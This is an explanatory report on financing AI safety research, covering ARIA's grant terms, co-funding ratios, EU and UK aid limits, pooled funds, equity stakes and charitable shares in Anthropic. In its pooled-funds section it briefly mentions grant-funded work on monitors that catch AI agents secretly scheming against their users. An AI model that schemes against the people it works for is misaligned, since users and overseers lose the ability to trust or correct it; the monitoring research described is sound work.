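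ARIA gives companies grants for basic research and research contracts for more mature technology. Grants include no profit, while contracts may include a profit margin of up to 10%, which the company must justify. ARIA does not require companies to put in their own money either way, though it welcomes contributions.

ARIA's latest Safeguarded AI call, which opened in May 2026, uses two sets of terms. According to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, teams that build software with provable security receive £2.5m to £3.5m each under ARIA's research funding terms. The original call also offered £2m to £3m, under commercial service terms, for a single team to attack that software and report its weaknesses. ARIA judges the builders partly on whether they can get their work used at large scale, including by starting companies. This may help the technology spread, but it also favours projects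 with a high private value, and paying the full cost of those projects leads to more overpayment.

ARIA reimburses actual costs, usually every quarter in arrears, though it may agree to monthly payments to help with cash flow. Companies must send evidence for every item above £100, and grant recipients must also have an outside accountant check their claims. The flat rate for overheads is more generous than the Alignment Project's, at 25% of labour plus 5% of other costs. For the sample budget, that comes to

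0.25 × £1.20m + 0.05 × £0.56m = £0.328m,

compared with £0.24m under the Alignment Project's rules.

Some of the limits are very detailed. ARIA's spending guidance (2026) allows £30 for dinner and no more than two alcoholic drinks a person. ARIA also won't pay for bonuses or share-based pay unless it has agreed to them in advance. The limit on pay could matter more, because shares can make up much of an AI engineer's pay.

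Companies normally own what they develop. ARIA takes a small royalty if a business outside the UK uses the results commercially. Companies must offer the resulting products to British government bodies at a price no higher than any other customer pays. Those with research contracts must also give these bodies a discount until the discounts add up to a capped amount of ARIA's costs.

### What cost rules leave with the company

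If the funder pays exactly the £2.0m of eligible costs in the sample budget, the company still keeps the tool's expected private value of £1.34m. Cost rules don't capture that value because they cover only the project's accounts, and the money would come from later sales. The company was willing to pay two-thirds of the cost itself, but checks on gifts or timesheets would not make it do so.

Refusing to pay some genuine costs reduces the overpayment, but only by accident. If the company had to absorb the £0.15m overrun, its expected gain would fall to £1.19m. A university department with the same overrun and nothing to sell would lose £0.15m. Very strict rules therefore do the most harm to recipients who can't make up the loss later.

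Under an ARIA research contract, the 10% margin would add £0.2m and bring the company's expected gain to £1.54m. The government might recover some of this through its discount. Suppose the discount were capped at £2.0m, and government bodies bought enough to use all of it whenever the product succeeded. With a 20% chance of success, the average recovery would be £0.4m, and the company's expected gain would still be £1.14m. The real recovery would probably be smaller, because government bodies would have to be very large customers to save £2.0m on a product that might earn its owners only £3m.

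Critics have objected to ARIA's terms on similar grounds. In *Dominic Cummings’ "moonshot" agency awarded £52m to US tech firms*, Amin and Wichers reported in May 2026 that ARIA does not normally take shares or intellectual property rights in the companies it funds. One of their examples is an award of nearly £9m for energy-efficient AI to Rain Neuromorphics, an American company backed by OpenAI's Sam Altman. ARIA replied that over 80% of its funding goes to teams based in the UK, and that its contracts ensure the UK benefits from its foreign awards. The reply does not address whether companies that already had wealthy investors would have done the work for less.

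## Splitting the cost with the private partner

A funder that expects a tool to earn money later can ask the company to pay part of the cost now. The co-funding ratio is the share of a project's cost that the funder pays, with the private partner paying the rest. In the running example, the company expects to earn £1.34m from a tool that costs £2.0m, so it can put in up to £1.34m without losing money on average. The funder need pay only

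£0.66m ÷ £2.0m = 33%.

| Funder's share | Funder pays | Company pays | Company's expected gain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | £0.60m | £1.40m | −£0.06m | Company declines |
| 33% | £0.66m | £1.34m | £0 | No overpayment |
| 50% | £1.00m | £1.00m | £0.34m | £0.34m overpaid |
| 70% | £1.40m | £0.60m | £0.74m | £0.74m overpaid |
| 100% | £2.00m | £0 | £1.34m | £1.34m overpaid |

If the funder pays only 30% of the cost, it loses the tool for the sake of £60,000. The right ratio also depends on the same guesses as the funding gap. The owners need 73% if they ignore the £40m outcome, and nothing if its chance is 4%. A university department with no plans to sell anything needs 100%.

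### How a shared bill changes the bargain

Splitting the cost gives the company less reason to inflate it. A company that bills £2.5m for the £2.0m tool gains £0.5m if the funder pays everything, but only about £0.17m if the funder pays 33%. Because the company is also spending its own money, it has a reason to drop work that is going badly.

The funder can also learn from the company's answer to the offer. If the company has stated its costs honestly and accepts 50%, it must expect to earn at least £1.0m from the tool, whatever it wrote in its application.

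A fixed ratio leads to the same adverse selection as a flat grant. Suppose a funder offers 50% to three companies, each of which could build a different £2.0m tool. The first expects to earn £0.54m from its tool, the second £1.34m and the third £2.14m. The first would lose £0.46m, so it refuses. The second accepts, and the funder overpays it by £0.34m. The third also accepts, but it would have built its tool anyway, so its whole £1.0m is overpayment. The funder has spent £2.0m to get one extra tool that needed only £0.66m. It has also failed to get the tool with the least commercial value, which is the kind a safety funder most wants to support.

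Cash is another obstacle. At 33%, the company has to find £1.34m before the tool earns anything. A large AI developer could afford this, but a start-up would need an investor. An investor who paid £1.34m for all the profits from the tool would only break even on average, with no reward for taking the risk. The start-up might therefore refuse a ratio that is correct in theory.

### Official rates

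Most public schemes set a maximum share of project costs they will fund, based on the type of research and the size of the firm, rather than calculating the funding gap for each project.

EU governments normally need the European Commission's approval before they subsidise a company. The General Block Exemption Regulation spares them this step if they keep within its limits. Measures under the regulation made up 69% of all active subsidy measures that governments reported in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Review of the General Block Exemption Regulation*. For research, governments can pay up to:

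- 100% of eligible costs for fundamental research, which seeks new knowledge with no direct commercial use in view
- 50% for industrial research, which seeks knowledge for new products or services, and for feasibility studies
- 25% for experimental development, which turns existing knowledge into prototypes and pilot versions

For industrial research and experimental development, medium-sized firms can get 10 percentage points more and small firms 20. A company can get another 15 points if, for example, it shares its results widely, including as open-source software. The total cannot exceed 80%.

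Innovate UK, the British government's innovation agency, uses the same scale, including the additions for size. The table applies its maximum rates to the testing tool.

| Type of work | Small firm | Medium firm | Large firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility study or industrial research | 70% (£0.74m overpaid) | 60% (£0.54m overpaid) | 50% (£0.34m overpaid) |
| Experimental development | 45% (£0.24m overpaid) | 35% (£0.04m overpaid) | 25% (company declines) |

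For fundamental research, Innovate UK (2023) allows rates of up to 100%.

The same tool could therefore attract between £0.5m and £1.4m. A small firm can claim an extra £0.5m if it persuades officials to classify the work as industrial research instead of experimental development. Lying about size is harder because Innovate UK's *General guidance* requires applicants to take parent and associated companies into account, so a large developer can't claim the small-firm rate by applying through a new subsidiary.

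The EU is about to replace its current aid regulation, which expires at the end of 2026. Lexxion's *The Draft New GBER*, a commentary on the proposed regulation, describes a new category of applied research that combines industrial research with experimental development, so governments that use it will no longer have to tell the two apart. The draft also allows higher rates for small amounts of aid. The Commission planned to have the new regulation in force on 1 January 2027. In late November, Legal 500's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) put the date at early 2027.

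The EU's own research programme, Horizon Europe, is more generous to companies. It pays 100% of their eligible costs in research and innovation actions, which produce new knowledge or explore whether a technology is feasible. In innovation actions, which are closer to the market, it normally pays companies 70% and non-profits 100%.

Some American defence agreements set a minimum for the private share instead. US defence agencies can commission prototypes through flexible contracts called "other transactions". A project can qualify if sources outside the federal government pay at least a third of its cost. It can also qualify without any cost share, for instance if a firm new to defence work plays a significant part. If the private partner paid a third of the testing tool's cost, the government would pay £1.33m, about twice the gap.

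All of these rates are maximums, and a funder can offer less, for example by taking competing bids. A rival with a gap of £0.9m would need 45%, so the company would have to bid slightly less to win. Under a published maximum of 70%, both would probably ask for 70%.

### Why rates fall as work nears the market

A company starting fundamental research doesn't know whether the work will lead to a product, and its rivals can learn from whatever it publishes. By the time it is refining a prototype, it has a better idea of what customers will pay and can keep more of the benefit. At that stage, the project's value to the company usually covers more of the cost, so the company needs a smaller subsidy. Governments also worry more about subsidising work that is close to market, because a subsidised product can take sales from an unsubsidised competitor.

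Much safety research leads to products that are ready to use but not ready to sell, contrary to what this reasoning assumes. The testing tool could be finished, reliable and used by every regulator in Europe without earning anything. If a large company built it from known methods, the work would count as experimental development and Innovate UK could pay at most £0.5m, so the company would decline. The EU's extra 15 percentage points for sharing results would raise the limit to 40%, or £0.8m, which is enough to close the gap.

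The scale can also be too generous. A developer's fundamental research into making models follow instructions may eventually improve everything it sells. The official limit is still 100%, because the limit depends on the type of research, not on who will profit from it.

Innovate UK has other ways to choose projects, but they suit safety funders even less. The £8m *Engineering Biology Investor Partnerships Round 1*, which its Innovation Funding Service opened in October 2026, offers grants to small and medium-sized firms only if they also secure money from a lead investor. The investor's decision is a useful check on a firm's commercial prospects, but the firms that pass it are those most likely to manage without a grant. In its *New plan to help the next generation of tech businesses thrive* (2026), Innovate UK promises to increase its backing as businesses prove their performance. That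 makes sense for an agency that wants British companies to grow, but a safety funder with the same policy would pay more as firms needed its money less.

### Computing credits and staff time

A company can cover its share with in-kind contributions, such as staff time, computing or access to its models, instead of cash. These may be exactly what the project needs, but someone has to put a price on them, and the company has a reason to choose a high one.

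Suppose a funder agrees to pay half the cost of the testing tool. The company spends £0.5m doing the computing on its own machines, but lists the cost as £1.0m, the price it would charge a customer.

| | Computing valued at cost | Computing valued at list price |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | £0.50m | £1.00m |
| All other costs | £1.50m | £1.50m |
| Stated cost of the project | £2.00m | £2.50m |
| Funder pays 50% | £1.00m | £1.25m |
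| Company's real contribution | £1.00m | £0.75m |
| Overpayment | £0.34m | £0.59m |

On paper, each side pays half. In fact, the funder pays 62.5% of what the tool costs.

Staff time causes the same problem. If an engineer costs the company £800 a day and it charges clients £2,000, 100 days of work could appear in the budget as £80,000 or £200,000. Credits for using an AI model are even harder to value. An extra experiment costs the company little more than electricity if its chips would otherwise be idle, but the company loses a sale if customers are waiting for them. Credits that the researchers never use cost the company almost nothing.

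Valuation rules deal with some of this. The Alignment Project lists materials from collaborators at cost. The US government's general grant rules value staff lent by another organisation at their normal pay plus benefits and overheads, which would rule out the £2,000 rate. Contributions must also be verifiable from the recipient's records and can't count towards two federal grants at once. But the rules allow donated supplies to be valued at up to their fair market value, and a cloud company that applied the same standard to computing could argue that its list price was the market price.

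EU rules require companies to buy outside research and patents at arm's length, meaning the price unconnected businesses would agree on. That helps when one company sells to another, but it doesn't settle what a company should charge a project for using its own machines.

A funder could write a stricter rule that values computing at the company's cost or the lowest price any customer pays, whichever is less, and counts only the credits that researchers use. It would need the right to inspect the company's accounts. The funder could also avoid most of the argument over the computing's value by fixing its own payment at £0.66m, since the company's valuation would then not change what the funder paid.

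Overstated contributions from third parties can also help a project meet other funding limits. In Innovate UK's *Biomedical Catalyst 2025* (2025), a competition for health companies, research organisations can account for no more than half of a project's total cost, which includes the costs of partners that receive no grant. Suppose a university's work costs £1.2m and a company's £0.8m, so the university's share is 60% and the project doesn't qualify. If an overseas partner joins and lists £0.4m of staff time, the university's share falls to 50% and the project qualifies, even if that time really cost £0.1m. The competition briefing warns applicants that the online system does not validate total project costs, so a person has to check them.

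### Pooling money from several funders

In a pooled fund, several funders share a project's cost and the recipient normally pays nothing. This lowers each funder's share but not the total overpayment. If four funders each put £0.5m into the testing tool, each pays 25%, but the company still receives £2.0m. Of that, £1.34m is overpayment, or about £0.34m per funder. Pooling works better for universities and non-profits with nothing to sell, since they need the full cost covered anyway. The Alignment Project pools grants in this way, along with computing and venture capital, according to Schmidt Sciences (2025).

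The AI Safety Fund, set up in October 2023, has more than $10m from AI companies and charitable donors. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the fund's backers. These four companies founded the Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced AI. The charitable donors include Schmidt Sciences, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.

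In December 2025 the fund announced 11 new recipients, chosen from over 100 proposals. They share more than $5m, an average of roughly $450,000 each. Most are universities or research groups. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, Apollo Research is building monitors to catch AI agents that scheme, or secretly work against the people using them. SecureBio is testing whether agents can carry out tasks that might enable large-scale harm.

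A newer call offers up to $10m for research on what happens when large numbers of AI agents from different organisations interact. Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences, ARIA and the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity, are backing it, with support from Google's philanthropic arm, Google.org. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announced the call in June, with a deadline of 8 August and awards due in the autumn. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety* lists two sizes of grant, up to $300,000 and from $300,000 to $1m, each lasting one or two years. If every grant were $1m, the money would pay for ten projects.

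Schmidt Sciences' call *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* deals with additionality more directly than the Alignment Project does. The call excludes commercial product development and is for "work that markets would not otherwise do", but it welcomes open tools and basic research that might later have commercial uses. The tool in the running example could be eligible if it tested groups of agents, even though its owners might one day earn £40m from it. The exclusion rules out the most obvious commercial projects but doesn't recover any profit from the rest.

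Public and charitable money can also go into the same pool. In 2023 the US National Science Foundation, a government agency that funds research, started *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* with Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and its partner foundation Good Ventures. The programme offered $20m over two years for research into guaranteeing the safety of systems that learn from data. Only American universities and non-profit organisations could apply. Smaller projects could receive up to $800,000 and larger ones up to $1.5m. The programme is now closed.

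The first awards came to $10.9m for 11 projects. They included work at Princeton on a system that monitors robots and intervenes when they act unsafely, according to the National Science Foundation's *NSF invests $10.9M in the development of safe artificial intelligence technologies*.

Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $5m to the programme, a quarter of the planned total. Each charitable dollar produced four dollars of safety research only if the NSF would otherwise have spent none of its $15m share on safety. If the agency had already planned to spend $15m on safety, the grant added $5m. If it had planned to spend $20m, the grant crowded out $5m of the NSF's own spending and added nothing to the total.

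The NSF prohibited voluntary cost sharing, in which applicants offer to pay part of a project's cost. The ban prevents wealthy universities from using their own money to improve their chances of winning a grant.

Recipients sometimes bear part of the cost even when nobody calls it co-funding. Innovate UK normally pays universities 80% of the full economic cost of their research, so on a £2.0m project the university has to cover the other £0.4m. At least one Schmidt Sciences programme limits overheads to 10%. If that means 10% of direct costs, the grant would cover up to £176,000 of overheads on the testing tool's £1.76m of direct costs. A university with actual overheads of £240,000 would have to cover the remaining £64,000.

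### Research paid for by the companies it examines

AI companies that put money into these pools help pay for research that may reveal faults in their own products. One purpose of the AI Safety Fund is to support independent evaluations of the most advanced models, and all four companies behind the Forum make such models.

This can distort research even if every researcher is honest and no company interferes. A group that hopes for another grant has a reason to avoid findings that would embarrass the donor. Donors also tend to choose work they find useful, so over several rounds, groups that help companies improve their models may grow faster than groups that conclude the companies should stop building them. People usually compare this to drug companies paying for trials of their own drugs. None of the three programmes above has published evidence of such distortion, but it would be hard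 to detect because researchers would never have proposed the missing work.

A company gains from this arrangement even if the findings are critical of it, because it can tell regulators and customers that it supports outside scrutiny. This reputational benefit doesn't appear in any budget, but it is part of the research's private value and a reason for public and charitable funders to ask the company to pay a larger share of the cost.

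Companies can also influence which questions researchers study. Three papers inspired the multi-agent call, and they came from three of its backers, Google DeepMind, ARIA and the Cooperative AI Foundation. The call excludes research on the safety of single agents, on the concentration of power, and on policy without a technical element. Schmidt Sciences says that other programmes cover some of these subjects and that the rest fall outside the call's technical focus. Any $10m call has to leave things out, but these exclusions would rule out a policy study without a technical element that argued companies should not release such agents.

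The main safeguard is to have someone other than the company run the programme. Schmidt Sciences manages the multi-agent call, and Renaissance Philanthropy administers OpenAI's contribution to the Alignment Project. The NSF went further and barred employees of its charitable partners, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, from taking part in any proposal, even as unpaid collaborators or by writing a letter of support. Neither organisation sells AI models, so the rule would be at least as useful when the partner is a company that does.

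The AI Safety Fund has lost some of this separation. The Meridian Institute, an outside body, ran the fund until June 2025, when the institute announced that it was closing. The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own association, then took over and now manages grants for research on the companies' models, although it could have looked for another outside manager.

Research groups with several funders are more independent because they can risk upsetting one of them. Grants that run for several years and let researchers publish without the donor's approval also help. These arrangements protect researchers' income and right to publish, but not their access to the models. Schmidt Sciences offers some researchers credits for using models from leading developers, and a developer that could withdraw access mid-project would have leverage over the work even if it had no say in the grant. Before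 admitting a company to a funding pool, the other funders could require it to promise access in writing for the full length of each project.

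## Taking an equity stake

To choose the right co-funding ratio, a funder has to estimate what the tool will earn. The estimate can be less accurate if the funder takes shares in the company, because its return then depends on what the tool actually earns.

### How investors price shares

The investor and the founders first agree what the company is worth. If they settle on £6m and the investor adds £2m in cash, the company is worth £8m afterwards, so the investor should own

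£2m ÷ £8m = 25%.

Investors call the £6m the pre-money valuation and the £8m the post-money valuation. A funder should ask which one a founder is quoting, because if the £8m were the pre-money figure, £2m would buy only 20%.

When the company later issues shares to someone else, the first investor owns a smaller fraction of it. This is called dilution. Suppose the company has grown to be worth £24m and a new investor pays £8m for 25% of the resulting £32m company. The first investor's stake drops from 25% to 18.75%, but it is worth £6m both before and after. Dilution costs the first investor money only if the new shares are underpriced. If the new investor got 40% for the same £8m, the first investor would have 15% of £32m, or £4.8m, and the £1.2m they lost would go to the new investor.

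Anthropic's fundraising shows that dilution matters little when the share price is rising. Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret* gives a share price of $14.10 in September 2025, when investors valued the company at $183 billion, and $58.90 in May 2026, when they valued it at $965 billion. Those figures imply that the number of shares grew from about 13.0 billion to 16.4 billion. An investor with 1% in September would have owned about 0.79% by May, but the stake's value would have risen from $1.8 billion to $7.6 billion.

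Valuations also depend on which shares people count. At its listing price of $83, Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion counting only the shares it had issued and $1.5 trillion "fully diluted", according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The larger figure includes shares the company had promised to employees and others but not yet issued.

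The same method gives an odd answer for the testing tool. Suppose a new company exists only to build it. Once the company has spent £2.0m, it owns something worth £1.34m on average, so its pre-money valuation is

£1.34m − £2.0m = −£0.66m.

A project with a funding gap is expected to lose the amount of that gap, so no commercial investor would buy in at any share price, even if the founders handed over every share.

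### Agreements that delay the price

A company with two employees and no product is hard to value. A convertible agreement lets the investor pay now and put off setting the share price until the company next sells shares. The common American form is the SAFE, or simple agreement for future equity. A convertible note works similarly but is a loan, so the company owes the money back if the note never converts into shares.

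Most of these agreements give the early investor a discount on the later price or a valuation cap, which is the highest valuation at which the money can convert into shares. The table assumes that a funder pays £0.5m and that the company's next investor values it at £20m before adding new money.

| Terms | Funder's share before the new money | Value |
|---|---|---|
| No discount or cap | 2.5% | £0.50m |
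| 20% discount | 3.1% | £0.625m |
| £5m cap | 10% | £2.00m |

A funder with no discount or cap takes on the risk of investing early but pays a later share price for its stake. Compared with the £5m cap, this transfers £1.5m from the funder to the founders and other early shareholders.

Geoff Ralston, a former president of the start-up programme Y Combinator, launched the Safe AI Fund in 2025 and planned to invest $100,000 at a time through SAFEs with a $10m valuation cap. These terms give the fund at least 1% of each company before new investors come in.

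A company funded by grants may never sell shares again or find a buyer, in which case a SAFE would not convert and the funder's £0.5m would amount to a grant. This matters more for safety work than for ordinary start-ups. The funder could ask for a date on which the SAFE converts at the cap even if the company has not sold shares or been bought.

Large companies use convertible agreements too. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) described Amazon's stake in Anthropic as a mixture of convertible notes, on undisclosed terms, and preferred stock, a class of shares whose holders usually get their money back first if the company is sold. Of Anthropic's $80.7 billion net loss for the first half of 2026, $72.4 billion came from changes in the value of convertible notes and similar agreements, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*. Anthropic had promised shares in return for money it had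 already received, and this obligation grew as the shares became more valuable. The stock went up and the company reported a loss, as Zvi notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, while whoever held the agreements had a matching gain.

### Sharing the testing tool with an investor

A funder can attract a private investor by letting the investor buy shares at a lower price than the funder pays. Suppose the funder puts £1.5m into the tool company for half the shares, and an investor puts in £0.5m for the other half. Each half is worth £0.67m on average.

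| Value of the tool | Probability | Funder's gain or loss | Investor's gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| £0 | 80% | −£1.5m | −£0.5m |
| £3m | 18% | £0 | £1.0m |
| £40m | 2% | £18.5m | £19.5m |
| Average | | −£0.83m | £0.17m |

The investor pays £0.5m for something worth £0.67m, so the funder overpays by £0.17m, compared with £1.34m under a full grant. The funder's net cost is £0.83m, which is the £0.66m gap plus the £0.17m overpayment.

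On equal terms, the funder and the investor would invest at the same time, at the same price and with the same risk. Each would pay £1.0m for half, and the investor would refuse because it would lose £0.33m on average. Equal terms protect a safety funder from overpaying its co-investor, but they cannot close a funding gap, and an investor that accepts them probably sees no gap. The funder should then ask why the project needs its money. A good reason might be that the investor had only half the cash.

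The funder could separate the two parts of the deal by giving the company a £0.66m grant and then investing £0.67m on equal terms with the investor. It would still pay £1.33m, and the investor would break even. The subsidy would then appear as a separate sum, which a board or auditor could question, instead of being hidden in the share price.

In these sums, the investor is indifferent to risk. If it required its shares to be worth, on average, twice what it paid, it would put in at most £0.33m, and the £0.5m deal would fail. The founders also get nothing except their salaries. If they kept 20% and the funder and investor had 40% each, the founders' shares would be worth £0.27m on average and the funder's net cost would rise to £0.96m. The £0.27m would be overpayment if the founders would have built the tool for a salary alone.

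A funder also needs patience and many investments before its returns are likely to come close to the average. Its half is worth £0.67m on average, but £0.40m of that comes from the one-in-fifty chance that the tool earns £40m. A funder with 20 such investments has about a one in three chance of seeing at least one £40m outcome. A charity with a single stake will probably lose its money.

### Public funds that favour private investors

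Several governments have given private investors better terms than their own in order to create a venture capital industry. Israel's Yozma programme, which began in 1993 with $100m, put most of its money into ten private venture funds. The private partners could buy out the government's share within five years for what it had paid plus interest, and most did. They shared the losses with the government but could keep nearly all of a large profit.

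The same option would rescue the equal-terms deal for the testing tool. Suppose each side puts in £1.0m, and the investor can buy the funder's half for £1.0m once the tool's value is known (leaving out interest). If the tool earns nothing, both lose their money. If it earns £3m, the investor buys the other half and makes £1.0m overall. If it earns £40m, the investor makes £38m. On average, the investor gains

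0.80 × (−£1.0m) + 0.18 × £1.0m + 0.02 × £38m = £0.14m,

so it accepts. The funder's net cost is £0.80m, slightly less than when it sold the investor cheap shares, but the funder can never make a profit. The option costs it £0.47m on average, £0.38m of which comes from the £40m outcome.

Britain's Enterprise Capital Funds tilt the profits in a different way. The government supplies up to two-thirds of a fund's money and private investors supply the rest. The government receives a fixed annual return first. After everyone has recovered their capital, private investors take a larger share of the profit than their share of the money. If the funder paid two-thirds of the cost of the tool and the investor one-third, and they recovered their capital in the same proportions, the investor would need about 57% of any profit to break even. At 70% it would gain £0.12m on average. (These figures leave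 out the government's fixed return.)

| Terms | Funder pays | Investor pays | Investor's average gain | Funder's net cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal terms | £1.00m | £1.00m | −£0.33m | Investor refuses |
| Cheaper shares for the investor | £1.50m | £0.50m | £0.17m | £0.83m |
| Option to buy the funder out | £1.00m | £1.00m | £0.14m | £0.80m |
| 70% of profit for the investor | £1.33m | £0.67m | £0.12m | £0.78m |

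All three workable deals cost roughly the same here, but misjudging the chance of the £40m outcome would affect them differently. If that chance were 4% instead of 2%, the investor's average gain would rise to £0.57m with cheaper shares and £0.92m with the option. A funder that fears it has underestimated a tool's prospects should therefore avoid selling an option on its shares.

*The Effects of Government-Sponsored Venture Capital* (Brander, Du and Hellmann, 2015) provides the best-known international evidence on public venture capital. It found that companies with both government-backed and private venture investors raised more money than those with only private investors, and much more than those with only government-backed investors. Markets with more government-backed venture capital also had more venture-funded companies and more venture funding per company, which suggests that public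 money mostly added to private money rather than replacing it. Companies with mixed funding were more likely to go public or be acquired, largely because they had raised more.

These results support investing alongside private partners, but they are weaker evidence than Howell's comparison of firms just above and below a cut-off. Government-backed funds may have picked companies that would have attracted more money anyway. Raising more money also doesn't show that a company needed the subsidy, and the study doesn't show how favourable an investor's terms had to be. A listing or a sale is a sensible goal for a ministry that wants to build an industry, but for a safety funder, a sale carries the risk that the buyer might close the company's open tool.

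### Charitable stakes in Anthropic

The largest returns on safety-minded investment so far have come from Anthropic. In 2024 the Ford Foundation paid $5m, Omidyar Network $1.5m and the Nathan Cummings Foundation $1m for shares in the company. ImpactAlpha's *With stakes in Anthropic, impact investors seek a seat* reports that together they bought just under 250,000 shares from the estate of the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX, in an $884m auction.

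Anthropic has since split each share into ten, so the foundations now have just under 2.5 million shares if they have kept them all. They paid the equivalent of about $3 a share. *Anthropic Aktie* (2026), a German investors' report, gives a closing price of $121.04 on 3 December 2026, two weeks after the company listed on Nasdaq. At that price the $7.5m investment is worth about $300m.

| Investor | Paid | Estimated value at $121.04 a share |
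|---|---|---|
| Ford Foundation | $5m | $202m |
| Omidyar Network | $1.5m | $61m |
| Nathan Cummings Foundation | $1m | $40m |
| Jaan Tallinn | About $60m | $22.7 billion |

The stake's value changes quickly. Anthropic's finance chief sold shares at $90.60 on 27 November, according to MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Shares Climb 4.1%*. At that price, the foundations' stake would have been worth about $227m. The lock-up may also prevent them from selling yet.

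This investment was very profitable, but it paid for no safety research. The $7.5m went to the FTX estate, not to Anthropic. The foundations bought at auction, so they had no reason to think they were overpaying. But Anthropic's work would have been the same if another bidder had won. Two or so other foundations dropped out of the deal because they doubted it would do any good. Mike Kubzansky of Omidyar Network recalled them asking, "What do they need our money for?"

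The buyers hoped for influence. In Observer's *The Case for Investing in Responsible A.I* (2024), leaders of the Ford Foundation and Omidyar Network presented the purchase as a way to earn a return while benefiting society. Kubzansky told ImpactAlpha that he wanted workers to have a say when companies introduced AI. But according to ImpactAlpha's *How impact investments in Anthropic can strengthen responsible innovation in tech*, the foundations negotiated no special agreement on Anthropic's social purpose, and their shares came with no specific governance or voting rights. The article argues that they could still have an outsized voice, and that investors have more influence when they invest earlier. The first claim is less persuasive, because the foundations own about one share in 7,000 and the seven founders have controlled 50.1% of the vote since the listing.

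Jaan Tallinn, one of the AI Safety Fund's donors, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, which raised $124m. Äripäev's *Jaan Tallinna rahaga AI-firma väärtus kasvas 183 miljardini* (2025) puts the valuation at $623m, while NDTV Profit's *This 'AI Doomer' Warned Of Threat To Humanity* cites $461m from the data company PitchBook. If both are post-money valuations, the round's investors got 20% of the company at the first valuation and 27% at the second.

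Tallinn has not disclosed his stake. CzechCrunch's *Dlouhé roky upozorňuje, že AI zničí lidstvo* reports a Forbes estimate that he invested about $60 million in total, that later rounds diluted his stake to 1.15%, and that his shares were worth $15.6 billion at the $83 listing price. That is about 260 times what he paid. Holders of more than 0.5% may have to wait up to a year after the listing to sell.

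Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient Giving's main donor, also invested in Anthropic in 2021. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved their stake into a non-profit in early 2025 so that they wouldn't profit personally from a sale. *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Matrice Jacobine, 2026) quotes a New York Times report that the stake is worth billions of dollars. The couple's spokesman would not name the non-profit.

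If Tallinn had given Anthropic his $60m as a grant, the $15.6 billion would now belong to the company's other shareholders. Few people in 2021 would have insisted on shares in the hope of such a gain. NDTV Profit, citing CNBC, reports that Tallinn did not expect the company to become profitable. The case for taking shares is strongest when a large profit seems too unlikely to bargain over, because the company will then sell them most cheaply.

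It is harder to tell whether the early investments made AI safer. Ordinary venture capitalists might have backed Anthropic's founders on similar terms, in which case the money added little to what the company could do. If the money did help Anthropic start, it also added a competitor to the race to build more powerful AI. Tallinn has said that having a company focused on safety is great but is also a form of proliferation. Moskovitz now says that he and Tuna invested "to promote safety, not racing" and that Anthropic and its rivals should slow down. A charity that depends on Anthropic shares would lose money if the companies slowed down.

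### Investors that specialise in safety

Some investors look for companies that sell safety products. Halcyon combines a charity that makes grants with a venture fund that buys shares, so it can choose the kind of money that suits each project. ImpactAlpha's *Shaping the algorithm*, a survey from February 2026, describes several others:

- Juniper Ventures has made more than a dozen early investments in companies working on AI security and related problems.
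- Mozilla Ventures, the investment arm of the Mozilla Foundation, started with $35m and backs what it calls trustworthy AI.
- Ex/ante raised $33m from investors including the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and the Ford Foundation, for tools that protect privacy, security and reliable information.
- Omidyar Network is setting up a fund, under the name Project Alexandria, to invest in AI infrastructure, assurance and alignment.

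Britain's Sovereign AI unit has up to £500m of public money to invest in the same market. Its main purpose is to strengthen the national AI industry, so safety companies compete with all other AI companies for its investment. The Alignment Project's private funders can also take shares in companies that apply to the project.

A fund that pays market prices for shares shouldn't overpay anyone, but it would turn down the testing tool, as any commercial investor would. Such a fund can still help when a company has good prospects but ordinary investors don't understand its product or would push the company towards something else. A charity that puts money into such a fund should compare it with other investments, and should not count the whole sum as extra safety research.

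### Should safety organisations be companies?

A funder can only take an equity stake in a company, and most AI safety groups are non-profits. In 2026, several writers argued that more of them should be companies.

The best argument for investing in safety companies is that safety research protects nobody until people use it, and companies are good at getting things used. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, points out that most AI runs outside the laboratories that develop it, in businesses and public services that can buy a monitoring tool but are unlikely to read a research paper. A company whose product is part of those systems also learns what goes wrong in them. It finds out quickly if the product is no use, because customers stop paying, whereas a non-profit can spend years on the wrong problem as long as its grantmakers remain convinced. Manifund's *Don't default to nonprofit*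 adds that donors typically take 3 to 12 months between funding rounds, while customers can respond within days.

Companies can also raise more money. BlueDot Impact puts venture investment in AI at roughly $190 billion in 2025, and notes that one start-up, Flapping Airplanes, raised $180 million in a single round. That is more than the $157 million that Coefficient Giving granted for technical AI safety in all of 2025. Manifund, a non-profit that runs a donation platform, doubts that the number of grantmakers can grow a hundredfold even if the funding does. It also argues that shares help attract staff, and that successful founders become the next generation of donors.

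Some of this evidence is thin. Flapping Airplanes is not a safety company, so its $180m shows how much investors will pay for AI in general. Manifund accepts that American non-profits have a tax advantage, which it calculates makes a donor's money go 59% further, but says an extra 10% chance of growing tenfold would be worth far more. That chance would increase an organisation's size by 90% on average, which is more than 59% but not overwhelmingly more, and the 10% is an assumption. Lysander Mawby, one of BlueDot Impact's writers, is building an AI safety company.

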